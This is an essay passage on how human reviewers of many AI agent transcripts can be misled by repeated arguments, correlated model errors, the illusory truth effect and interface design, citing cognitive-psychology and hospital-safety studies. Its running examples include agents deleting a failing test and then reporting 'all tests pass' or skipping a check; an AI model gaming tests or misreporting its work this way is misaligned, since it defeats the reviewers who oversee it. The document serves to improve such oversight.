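*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) examined how often people use a solution they have just read when they meet a similar problem on another subject. Participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would destroy a large force but not a small one, so he sends small groups down many roads at once. Participants then had to work out how to treat a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

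In one experiment, 27 students memorised this story along with two irrelevant ones and then tried to solve the tumour problem. Of the 12 students told that one of the stories might help, 11 found the solution. Only 3 of the 15 without this hint did, and two of those three said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups had recalled the general's story about equally well, so most of the students without a hint had the solution in memory but didn't think of it.

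Students did better when they memorised only the general's story. 43% solved the problem without a hint, and 76% had solved it after a hint. In a control group that read an irrelevant story, 10% solved it.

Similarly, a reviewer who has read an argument in transcript 9 may not think of it when a version appears in transcript 40. Two coding tasks are more alike than a siege and a tumour, which should help her. But she has read sixty transcripts rather than three stories, and nobody has told her that an earlier one is relevant.

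### What brings an earlier text to mind

Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, 1993) measured which kinds of similarity remind people of something they have read. In their second experiment, 36 students read 32 short stories. A week later, they read 20 new stories, each similar to an old one, and wrote down any old story that came to mind.

In one of the old stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk with featherless arrows and misses. The hawk gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. One new version kept the plot but changed the characters. A country fires missiles at its neighbour and misses, the neighbour offers to sell it computers, and the country promises peace. Another version kept similar characters but changed the plot. An eagle gives a sportsman some of her feathers in return for a similar promise, and he later shoots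 her with a bolt fitted with those feathers.

Other students rated pairs of stories for soundness, meaning how well they could predict one story from the other. All the new stories shared some basic events with the old ones, such as an attack or a gift. The table gives Gentner and colleagues' results.

| What the new story shared with the old one | Students recalled the old story | Soundness (1–5) |
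|---|---|---|
| Similar characters and the same plot | 56% | 4.41 |
| The same plot only | 12% | 4.16 |
| Similar characters only | 53% | 2.70 |
| Neither | 9% | 2.58 |

Sharing a plot with the new story made little difference to whether students remembered an old one. But when students had both stories in front of them, a shared plot largely determined whether they thought the match was sound, so they could tell a good match from a poor one.

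Similar characters were a better reminder of an old story than a shared plot in all three experiments that compared them, though the rates varied between experiments. In the first, students recalled 78% of the old stories that had similar characters but a different plot from the new one, and 44% of those that shared only its plot.

The students had not simply forgotten the plots. In a final experiment, 14 students chose between two new versions with similar characters and picked the one with the original plot 82% of the time. Another 13 students chose between versions with unfamiliar characters and were right only 55% of the time, close to chance. They presumably remembered the plots just as well, but nothing in the new versions reminded them of the old story.

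An argument reused on a different coding task is like a story that shares only its plot with another. A reviewer would more easily connect two transcripts about the same file, even if the agents reasoned quite differently. She has a better chance of noticing an argument that recurs on the same task, because the details around it recur too. In *Reviving inert knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) report that when one story reminds people of another, it is usually largely because the characters and settings are similar. But they argue that working out the abstract principle behind an example helps people recall others with the same structure.

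### Four articles, one expert

Even a reviewer who notices that eleven agents gave the same argument might be too impressed by their number. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested this with invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Some participants read four favourable articles, each citing a different expert, and one unfavourable article. Others read the same articles, except that all four favourable ones cited the same expert. A comparison group read one article on each side.

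Five experiments followed this design, with 240 people in each. The table shows how many points more confident people were than the comparison group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Claim | Four separate sources | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy will improve | +15 | +13 |
| Sweden should adopt a tax policy (student essays) | +12 | +11 |
| Japan's economy, after participants had identified the sources | +14 | +11 |
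| Japan's economy, only participants who had said separate sources were more believable | +20 | +14 |
| A bear was at a local school | +23 | +4 |

In the first experiment, one expert cited four times was almost as persuasive as four experts. Poor source memory doesn't explain this, because participants could pick out the cited experts from a list at well above chance, and the pattern was the same among those who identified every expert correctly.

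The evidence that people ignore the difference entirely is weaker. The six-point gap in the fourth row was not statistically significant, but each group had only about 40 people, so participants may still have discounted the shared source somewhat. In the third experiment, the gap became significant when Yousif and colleagues left out the most extreme ratings.

The clear exception is the bear case, where people seem to understand that four reports of one sighting are still one sighting. Reviewers might be similarly careful with repeated claims that rest on observation, such as that a test failed, but less careful with repeated judgements, such as that a check is unnecessary.

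### When people do discount repetition

Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022), in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, suggest another explanation for the economic articles. Readers may have assumed that the four economists all relied on the same data, in which case four experts would not be much better than one.

Their own experiments are closer to recycled reasoning, because all the posts on a claim gave essentially the same reason in different words. In the first, 111 people rated 12 claims before and after reading four social media posts about each. The posts shared either one news article or four articles based on separate evidence. People changed their minds by about the same amount in both cases. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which one person wrote all four posts. People gave separate sources more weight only in a third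 experiment, where the posts made clear that the writers had based their conclusions on the evidence.

People also differ in whether they give more weight to independent sources. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), 78 people judged 60 claims, and most were insensitive to whether a consensus came from independent or shared sources. Only 23% consistently preferred an independent consensus, a finding cited by Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*.

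They also tested whether the illusion lasts beyond four repetitions. In their first experiment, 132 people read up to ten posts in favour of genetically modified crops, which cited either one expert throughout or a different expert each time. Confidence rose equally in both conditions over the first four posts. After that, it levelled off when the posts cited the same expert but kept rising when they cited different ones. A second experiment with posts against the crops gave a similar result.

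This suggests that a reviewer's confidence might stop growing well before the eleventh transcript. But Connor Desai and colleagues excluded participants who misremembered the sources, including anyone in the single-expert group who thought they had seen more than two names. Their result therefore applies to people who knew that one expert appeared repeatedly. An argument in a transcript has no name attached, and a reviewer who doesn't recognise a repeated argument has no reason to discount it.

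The closest evidence from people using AI is *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), in which 127 people discussed questions in a group chat with three AI agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions most when all three agents opposed them from the start. However, some became suspicious when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, and held their own view more firmly. The experiment didn't vary whether the agents had separate evidence, so it doesn't show whether people would discount agreement that rests on one argument.

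### What ten agreeing outputs are worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much information repeated judgements add when they tend to be wrong together. Suppose that n outputs answer the same kind of question and are each right with probability p. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. It is 0 if a mistake in one output makes a mistake in the other no more likely, and 1 if they always err together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the variance of their average as

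p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For independent outputs, r is 0 and the variance is p(1 − p)/n. The n correlated outputs are therefore as precise as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten outputs with r = 0.6 are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent ones. The table gives other cases.

| Error correlation (r) | 10 outputs | 60 outputs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 10 |
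| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) explains that adding more judges cannot increase the independent evidence indefinitely if their errors remain positively correlated. If the correlation between their errors is r, any number of judges provides at most as much evidence as 1/r independent judges. At r = 0.6, reading fifty more outputs would add almost nothing.

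The formula assumes that all outputs are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula gives an exact ratio of variances for the average error only if all the errors have the same variance. Real batches are less regular. Suppose five of ten outputs repeat one argument and always err together, while the other five are independent. The average correlation is 0.22, so the formula gives 3.3. But the formula describes a plain average, which counts the repeated argument five times. A reviewer who recognises the repetition and counts that argument once has six independent judgements, nearly double the formula's figure.

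Studies need to measure correlated errors rather than agreement, because accurate models agree simply by being right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates the correlation separately for correct and incorrect responses. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that the judgements of five models were worth about 1.6 independent ones, but it seems to have pooled all the packages. With that method, five perfect models would appear to be worth only one, so the true figure is probably higher than 1.6.

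### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average; picking among the wrong answers at random would have given 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

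These percentages leave out the questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so they are not values of r. Random picking is also a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably choose those too.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right and the best single model got 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

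Other studies measured the correlation used in the formula. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, making them equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, and some of the models' correlation may reflect unforeseeable events.

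Two runs of one model probably share even more mistakes than two models from one company do. But these studies compared only answers, and two models can choose the same wrong answer for different reasons, so the studies don't show how often models reuse the same faulty reasoning.

### Is agreement still evidence?

Agreement between outputs is usually some evidence that they are right, and people treat it that way. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,197 people, in which participants judged informants who agreed to be more accurate and more competent. The effect was weaker when the informants shared a systematic bias. Under the formula, too, ten outputs worth 1.6 independent ones are still better evidence than one.

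A reviewer who counts recycled reasoning as fresh evidence can become far too confident. Suppose agents are right 70% of the time about whether a check is necessary, whichever answer is correct, and the reviewer starts out undecided. After one agent calls the check unnecessary, the odds that it is right are 7 to 3. If eleven agents reach that conclusion independently, the odds are about 11,000 to 1. If all eleven repeat one argument, and are either all right or all wrong, the odds are still 7 to 3.

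An agent that reuses an argument can still add evidence if it checks the facts again. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) advises clinicians not to treat repeated agreement as a second opinion unless the later agent has re-examined the source material and contributed something, such as new evidence or a challenge to an unsupported claim. For example, eleven agents might argue that a check is unnecessary because the server already performs it. The reviewer has eleven observations if each agent looked at its own server's code, but only one untested assumption if none of them did.

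Reusing a sound argument is harmless in itself, and recognising it can save the reviewer time because she has to verify the logic only once. She still has to verify each time that the premises hold, since the server might perform the check in ten of the projects and not in the eleventh.

She needs to recognise recycled reasoning when she uses the eleven agents' agreement to decide whether skipping the check was safe. She also needs to recognise it when she discovers a flaw in the argument late in the day. If she finds the flaw in transcript 44, she has to work out which earlier transcripts she passed because of the same argument and look at them again. She doesn't need to recognise it to decide whether a particular agent deleted a test, or to count how often agents skipped the check, since all eleven skipped it whatever their reasons.

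## Does meeting a claim repeatedly make it look truer?

In the sixty-transcript example, several closing messages repeat an untested claim that a software library fails under heavy load, and the reviewer comes to believe it. She may believe it just because it has become familiar, rather than because of how many agents agree, as in the illusion of consensus.

The illusory truth effect, in which repeated claims look truer, is small but well established. Researchers have tested it on professional content moderators, who check posts for technology companies, but not on reviewers of AI output. The moderators judged headlines slightly more accurate if they had seen them before. Readers seem to avoid most of the effect if they judge whether a claim is true when they first see it, but this may not work if they lack the knowledge to judge.

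### Why a familiar claim seems true

*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes the original experiment from 1977. People judged plausible statements in three sessions, with some statements repeated each time. They rated the repeated statements as truer with every session, whether the statements were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") or false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials").

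The usual explanation for why repeated claims look truer is fluency, the ease with which people process something. A sentence is easier to read the second time, and people have learned that easily read statements are often true. They can discount the ease if they know where it comes from. *The Trajectory of Truth* notes that people may do this when the repetition is obvious.

A reviewer who remembers reading about the library in three closing messages, none backed by a test, can explain why the claim feels familiar. If she has forgotten where she read it, she may take the familiarity as a sign of truth. In *Reading is believing* (Henkel and Mattson, 2011), students read statements from one reliable and one unreliable source. Repeated statements seemed more valid to them whichever source they came from, even when the students remembered little about the statements or their source.

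Repetition can also lead to an actual source-monitoring error. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* discusses the source dissociation hypothesis alongside fluency. Under this hypothesis, people wrongly attribute an earlier encounter with a statement to an independent outside source, so the statement seems to have separate support.

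In *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2024) asked 773 people across four experiments whether they had known various trivia statements before the study. People said yes more often for statements they had read earlier in the study, and they also came up with sources for this supposed knowledge. A reviewer who has read in AI output that a software library has a weakness might likewise write that the weakness is well known, and sincerely believe she learned of it in her years as a programmer.

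Other explanations give source memory a smaller role. In referential theory, repetition strengthens the links between the ideas in a statement, so that they seem to belong together. *Illusory implications* mentions a simpler proposal, that people believe any idea by default and can reject it only afterwards. More than one of these explanations may be right. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, for example, found that repetition shortened reading times and biased people's answers.

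Some researchers doubt that the effect is a flaw. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that believing repeated statements makes people more accurate when a source is usually, but not always, right. That seems sensible when the source is a careful colleague, who is unlikely to make the same mistake twice, but it is less reassuring for AI outputs, which often share mistakes.

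### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It measured the effect as g, the difference in truth ratings between repeated and new statements, in standard deviations. The table gives its estimates, corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects.

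| | g | 95% interval | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.44 | 366 |
| People judged truth at first reading | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| People did an unrelated task at first reading | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| People only read or listened | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| Ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
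| Repeated in the same words | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| Repeated in different words | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |

The effect of repetition depended heavily on what people did when they first encountered a statement. General warnings that some statements might be false made no significant difference, whether people read them before the first encounter or before the test. When there were specific signs that a particular statement was false, people on average rated repeated statements as slightly less true than new ones (g = −0.18).

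The effect was no smaller when the wording changed. The figure for reworded claims was higher, but it rests on only 16 estimates and doesn't differ significantly from the figure for identical wording. Still, it suggests agents that paraphrase a false claim could be as persuasive as agents that copy it.

Many of the original papers left out statistics needed for the calculation, so Ye and colleagues had to estimate them. The overall result stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 when the lowest and highest plausible values were used instead. The studies also varied widely, so 0.37 is a poor prediction for any particular setting.

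### Content moderators

Professional reviewers might be expected to resist the effect, since they evaluate content all day. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested this at TaskUs, a company that moderates content for technology firms. Their first experiment involved 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, who took part during their shifts.

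The moderators rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones on a six-point scale. They rated the repeated headlines 0.10 points higher on average, and the effect was similar for true and false ones.

Participants in a study by Lin and colleagues rated 48.5% of repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of new ones. The difference is 3.2 percentage points, or about one extra headline in thirty, which Lin and colleagues report as a relative increase of 7.1%. In their abstract, they describe this as an increase in belief after exposure to false claims, but the figure covers true and false headlines together.

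Moderators rated true headlines 0.66 points higher than false ones, a much larger effect than that of repetition. Still, a small but consistent bias toward believing repeated claims could matter to someone who makes hundreds of decisions, especially about claims she is unsure of.

Lin and colleagues then tested a remedy on members of the public in both countries and on a new group of moderators. At first, about half of each sample rated the headlines for interest, as before, and the rest rated them for accuracy. Everyone later judged the accuracy of old and new headlines. The table shows how many points repetition added to the accuracy ratings of false headlines.

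| | Participants | Interest first | Accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, India | 997 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| Public, Philippines | 1,184 | +0.12 | −0.05 |
| Moderators | 239 | +0.09 | −0.06 |

The last figure comes from subtracting the estimated benefit of the remedy (0.15 points) from the effect in the interest group. That benefit is uncertain for the moderators (95% interval 0.02 to 0.28). Another 50 moderators dropped out, and the survey software did not record which group they were in. But the two larger samples gave nearly the same result, which makes it more believable.

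The experiments did not measure the decisions moderators make at work, and they tested only one earlier encounter with each headline, shortly before the final rating. They do show that reviewing experience doesn't by itself make people immune. Moderators who were thinking about whether a headline was interesting were about as susceptible as the public.

### When judging truth first fails

People can check a claim against their knowledge only if they know something relevant. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, tested this with false statements such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". In their third experiment, 68 students rated statements for either interest or truth, then rated the truth of both those statements and new ones. A quiz at the end showed which of the facts each student knew. The fourth experiment repeated this with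 89 students and a two-day gap before the final ratings.

The table shows how many points repetition added to the ratings of false statements on a six-point scale.

| First rating | Did the student know the fact? | Tested immediately | Tested after two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Yes | +0.29 | +0.20 |
| Interest | No | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Truth | Yes | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Truth | No | +0.15 | +0.17 |

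When students knew the relevant fact, repetition didn't sway those who had first judged whether the claims were true (neither negative figure is statistically significant). Judging truth first didn't protect them when they didn't know the fact. Repetition swayed students who had instead rated how interesting the claims were, even when they knew the fact.

In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found that judging whether claims were true on first reading protected people from finding repeated claims truer, even when they couldn't have known the answers. The claims were about products from invented brands. Among the 527 people who only read the claims at first, repeated ones later seemed truer than new ones, but there was no significant difference among the 519 who judged their truth at first.

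These results are hard to reconcile. Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a claim store their verdict with it, and can sometimes recall that verdict instead of relying on how easy the claim is to read. If this can work without knowledge of the subject, it should also have helped Brashier and colleagues' students. Perhaps product claims give readers more to judge, such as whether they sound like a sales pitch. Someone who doesn't know who wrote *The Brothers Karamazov* has little basis for judging the statement that Tolstoy did.

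If people do rely on remembered judgements, an initial judgement helps only when it is right. A reviewer who decides in the morning that the library probably fails might remember that judgement in the evening and treat it as something she has checked.

The protection from judging a claim's truth also fades. Bell and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which the illusory truth effect returned after a week, even though people had judged the claims' truth when they first saw them. Ye and colleagues think the protection may wear off after about two days, although Brashier and colleagues still found it at that point for facts that people knew. A reviewer who checks claims on Monday would be safer writing her report that afternoon than the following week.

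Bell and colleagues also labelled the claims as advertising or as scientific studies during the first reading, but not when people later rated how true they were. People who had only read the claims the first time rated the two kinds about equally true. Those who had also judged their truth at that point rated the advertising claims slightly lower. This fits the idea that knowing a source is doubtful does little to protect people later unless they use that knowledge to judge the claim at the time.

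### From one encounter to hundreds

Ye and colleagues left out studies in which people saw a statement more than once before the test, but a reviewer may see the same claim in dozens of transcripts. Hassan and Barber came closer to this in their second experiment, in which people rated how interesting they found trivia statements that each appeared 1, 9, 18 or 27 times in a session of about an hour. A week later, 57 people rated the truth of these statements and of new ones on a six-point scale.

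| Earlier encounters | Average truth rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

The first encounter added 0.62 points, the next eight together added 0.52, and the last eighteen added 0.09. If this pattern holds for reviewers, someone who has met a claim in ten transcripts has already felt most of the effect, and fifty more would make little difference. But some of the 151 people who agreed to take part did not finish, and those who did may not be typical. The statements were also all true, obscure and unrelated to any decision the participants had to make.

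Very frequent repetition could make people suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe a study of a newspaper interview that repeated one claim up to seven times. Repetition in itself made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their trust. A reviewer who notices that every agent makes the same claim about the library might start to doubt the claim.

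The effect may also depend on the mix of claims. According to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, it is reliable only when people see easy and difficult statements together. A repeated claim would stand out as easy to read in a varied batch, but familiarity might influence the reviewer less if nearly everything in the batch recurs.

### Style raters and fact-checkers

Like the moderators who rated headlines for interest, someone who rates AI answers for tone, or for whether they follow a content policy, reads false claims without having to judge whether they are true. This needn't affect her ratings for tone, but if she checks facts the next day, some of those claims may seem more plausible to her than to someone seeing them for the first time.

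A fact-checker who assesses each claim when she first sees it is more like the protected groups. She is best protected on subjects she knows. If she has never used the software library, asking herself whether it fails under load may not help, and she would need to look up the answer or test the library. The participants in these experiments had to judge from what they already knew, so the results don't show how well looking things up protects people against the effect of later repetition.

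Repetition could also affect a reviewer's opinion of the models. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports, based on four experiments, that repeating statements makes their source seem more credible. If this applies to AI, a model that makes the same confident claim in many transcripts could seem more reliable than one whose claims vary.

Long AI answers are harder to compare with the experiments. Lin, Bell, Brashier and their colleagues had people rate claims one at a time, whereas a single answer may contain thirty claims, most of them incidental to what the reviewer is checking. Even a conscientious fact-checker will probably assess only some of them and read the rest. She could then read the false claim about the library in every transcript without ever checking it, and find it more familiar each time.

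## Which changes to the reviewing interface help?

An interface can keep the source of each passage in view, make different sources look different, or place similar passages side by side so that the reviewer can compare them without relying on memory. Researchers have tested side-by-side display on people reading AI outputs, but measured how well people compared the outputs, not how well they remembered which was which. The best evidence on showing the source and making sources look different comes from hospitals, where clinicians sometimes order a drug or test for the wrong patient.

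### Fifty answers from two models

In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues report an early test with 24 graduate students. Each student looked at 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4 to the same request for advice, such as how to get the most out of a book without reading all of it. They had up to ten minutes to list as many differences between the models as they could.

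Each participant did the task twice, with a different request each time. One time they used a plain list of answers, which they could group by model. The other time they used an interface that laid the answers out in a grid and could highlight or align similar wording.

The students listed significantly more differences with the new interface, and most found the task easier with it. But they also spent longer, 9.7 minutes compared with 8.8. Those who spent longer tended to list more, so some of the gain may have come from persistence. The score also counted every difference a student wrote down, whether or not it was true of the models, so a higher score doesn't show that a reviewer's comparisons would become more accurate.

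With the plain list, many students forgot what they had concluded about one model while they scrolled to the other. The grid let them see both models at once. Seeing both probably helps while they are comparing, but the result doesn't show what they would have remembered the next day.

The new interface made no measurable difference when the same students chose and edited one of nine rewritten emails. They could read all nine in a few minutes, and nearly everyone was happy with the result with either interface. Choosing an email is also a different task from comparing models, so the experiment doesn't show how many outputs a reviewer needs to have before such an interface is worthwhile.

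### How the software aligns sentences

The students' favourite view gave similar sentences in different answers the same colour. Gero and colleagues call the method behind it positional diction clustering. It works as follows:

1. The software splits every answer into sentences and puts each sentence in a group of its own.
2. For each pair of sentences, it counts the words in each that also appear in the other, and divides by the total number of words in both. This is their text similarity.
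3. It multiplies the text similarity by 1.5 and adds a score for how closely the sentences' positions in their answers match.
4. It goes through the pairs, starting with the most similar wording. If a pair's total is above 1.2, it merges the groups the two sentences belong to, provided that at least 70% of the sentences in the merged group come from different answers.
5. It puts the groups in order of where their sentences usually appear.

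Users can see the groups as colours in the grid or as a list with each group's sentences one below another. In the list, the software greys out any word that matches the word in the same position in the line above.

Suppose one transcript contains "The agent ran all the tests" and another contains "The agent deleted all the tests". The sentences share five of their six words, so their text similarity is 10/12, or 0.83. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.25, which is enough for a match even if the sentences are at opposite ends of their transcripts. In the list, only "deleted" would stay dark in the second line, and a reader would probably notice it. In the grid, both sentences would have the same colour.

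Sentences in the same position need far less in common to be grouped. If a perfect match in position scores 1, a text similarity of just over 0.13 is enough, which two sentences could reach by sharing words like "the" and "a". This may be one reason some groups grew so large that it was unclear why two sentences belonged together. A shared colour suggests that sentences play a similar part in their answers, but the sentences may make different claims.

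The greying compares words by their position in the line, so one added word can make the rest of the sentence look rewritten. If the first sentence is "The agent deleted the tests" and the second is "The agent never deleted the tests", every word after "never" moves along by one and no longer matches.

In the list, a coloured square shows which model produced a sentence, but not which answer it came from. Users asked to see the answer too. One, who used the tool to study trademark confusion, also needed the surrounding sentences to understand a sentence. A reviewer with this view could see that model B deleted a test, but she would still have to work out that it happened in transcript 41.

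A later tool, AbstractExplorer, partly solves this problem. It lines up sentences from many scientific abstracts and highlights each sentence's role (*Open Response Explorer*, 2026). It can also show the text around a sentence in the original paper (*Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, 2025). A transcript viewer could do the same and add a link to the exact place in the run.

### What later tools have measured

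In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GROVE, a tool that merges many outputs into one diagram. Words the outputs share appear once, and lines branch off where the outputs differ. In three online studies, people used both this diagram and a plain list of the same outputs, which were short descriptions of fantasy monsters and places.

| Task | People compared | Accuracy with the diagram, compared with the list |
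|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets of outputs is more varied | 36 | 12 points higher |
| Answer questions about 20 outputs from one prompt | 26 | 6 points lower |
| Compare 20 outputs from one prompt with 20 from another | 40 | 10 points lower |

All three differences were statistically significant. The diagram helped people judge overall variety, but the list was better for details. For some questions in the last task, people saw a sentence and had to say which prompt had probably produced it. Reviewers do something similar when they attribute a passage to a model, so the result suggests that a merged view is poorly suited to attribution. But people seem to have had the outputs available while they answered, so the studies tested reading more than memory.

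One participant complained that using the list meant having to "remember what you read 20 lines ago". Most participants liked the idea of combining the diagram with a list, though Reif and colleagues did not test this. They found that the diagram became unreadable when long outputs differed widely, so it would work poorly for most agent transcripts.

Merging words that outputs share can create a source error on the screen. Suppose one output reads "The agent ran the tests and reported success" and another reads "The agent deleted the tests and asked for help". If the diagram shows "the tests and" only once, a reader can follow a path that reads "The agent deleted the tests and reported success", which appears in neither output. GROVE reduces this risk by drawing each output as its own continuous line.

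Other tools break outputs into smaller pieces. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) asked 160 people to choose the more helpful of two AI responses. Its interface splits both responses into single claims, links similar ones and fades those it rates as less relevant to the user's question. People agreed with the preferences in an existing dataset 66.3% of the time with this interface and 61.6% without it, but each choice took 18 seconds longer with the interface.

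That is a modest gain on a task with only two outputs, both on the screen. A reviewer would also need to be careful with the fading, because a deleted test may be the most important thing in the transcript even if it has little to do with the user's question. GPT-4 occasionally adds or changes words when it splits the responses. The original responses stay on the screen, but the reviewer might later remember GPT-4's wording as part of the original.

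*LLMartini* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) merged the passages on which several models agreed and coloured the differences. The 18 people who tried it worked faster and with less mental effort than when they combined responses by hand. Merging is useful for writing one good answer from several. But a reviewer who has to report on each model needs to know which ones contributed to the merged passage, and measures of speed and satisfaction don't show whether she would know this.

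### One word in three hundred

Software can also look for near-duplicates before the reviewer starts. A common method compares overlapping sequences of three words. "The agent deleted a test" contains three of them: "the agent deleted", "agent deleted a" and "deleted a test". The software lists the distinct sequences in both outputs and calculates

similarity = sequences found in both / sequences found in either.

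A 300-word output has 298 three-word sequences. If another output differs only in one word somewhere in the middle, such as "unsafe" instead of "safe", three of those sequences change. The two outputs then share 295 sequences and each has three of its own, so their similarity is 295/301, or 0.98 (assuming no sequence repeats within an output).

The score is even less sensitive to a single word in longer texts. Changing one word lowers the similarity to 0.88 in a 50-word output, but only to 0.998 in a 3,000-word one. A team that treated everything above 0.95 as a duplicate would merge the long outputs but not the short ones, even though the change could matter just as much in both. The method would also miss most recycled reasoning, since two agents can make the same argument without sharing any three-word sequence.

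A high similarity score is a good reason to put two outputs next to each other, but not to hide one of them. TREC's assessors contradicted themselves less often when similar documents probably appeared close together. Even with no text hidden, a student in Gero and colleagues' experiment stopped reading highlighted sentences in full, saying, "I knew that I already heard them before". This saves time when the sentences say the same thing, but if the student had skipped one that differed by a "not", the highlighting would have helped to conceal the difference.

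It is safer to grey out only the matching words and leave every changed word prominent. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) describes a close-reading tool that shows two responses side by side and marks the word-by-word differences. This suits a reviewer who already knows which two transcripts to compare. Sixty transcripts make 1,770 possible pairs, so she would still need software to suggest which pairs to compare.

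A reviewer may need to judge identical passages differently. "All tests pass" may be true in transcript 8 but false in transcript 52, where the agent deleted the failing test. Software that collapses the two messages into one should still show how many runs contained the message and let the reviewer open each run. It shouldn't copy her verdict from one run to another.

### Orders for the wrong patient

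Hospitals have tested interface changes on a much larger scale. Placing an order in the wrong patient's record resembles entering a verdict for the wrong transcript more than misremembering a transcript the next day. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that attributed most of these orders to interruptions, in which clinicians switched to another record to deal with something else and then stayed in it by mistake.

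Researchers count wrong-patient orders by looking for orders that a clinician cancels within ten minutes and then places for another patient within the next ten. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, checked 223 such events and confirmed 170 (76%) as real errors. They estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Earlier estimates from voluntary reports were about nine a year in an average hospital, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

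The measure misses errors that nobody notices within minutes, so the true number could be higher. A review platform could similarly count comments that a reviewer deletes from one transcript and soon afterwards posts on another, though this count would also miss mistakes that the reviewer never notices.

Adelman and colleagues then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups. One group worked as usual. Another saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen and had to click to confirm. The third had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before they could order anything. Over about 900,000 ordering sessions, the click reduced the odds of an error by 16% (95% interval 2% to 28%), and typing reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%).

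Typing the patient's initials worked much better than clicking, probably because people can click without reading the patient's identity but have to find the initials to type them. An emergency department that introduced a similar step had 35% fewer near-misses over eight weeks, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016). That project had no randomised comparison, but its result is close to the trial's.

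A reviewing interface could require reviewers to enter the model and the task before it accepts a serious finding. Asking every time would slow reviewers down, and they might start pasting the answer without looking. Weatherford and colleagues note a similar workaround in hospitals, where some staff scan a copy of a patient's barcode away from the bedside. The software accepts the copy, but the scan doesn't confirm who is in the bed.

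### Photographs and distinct names

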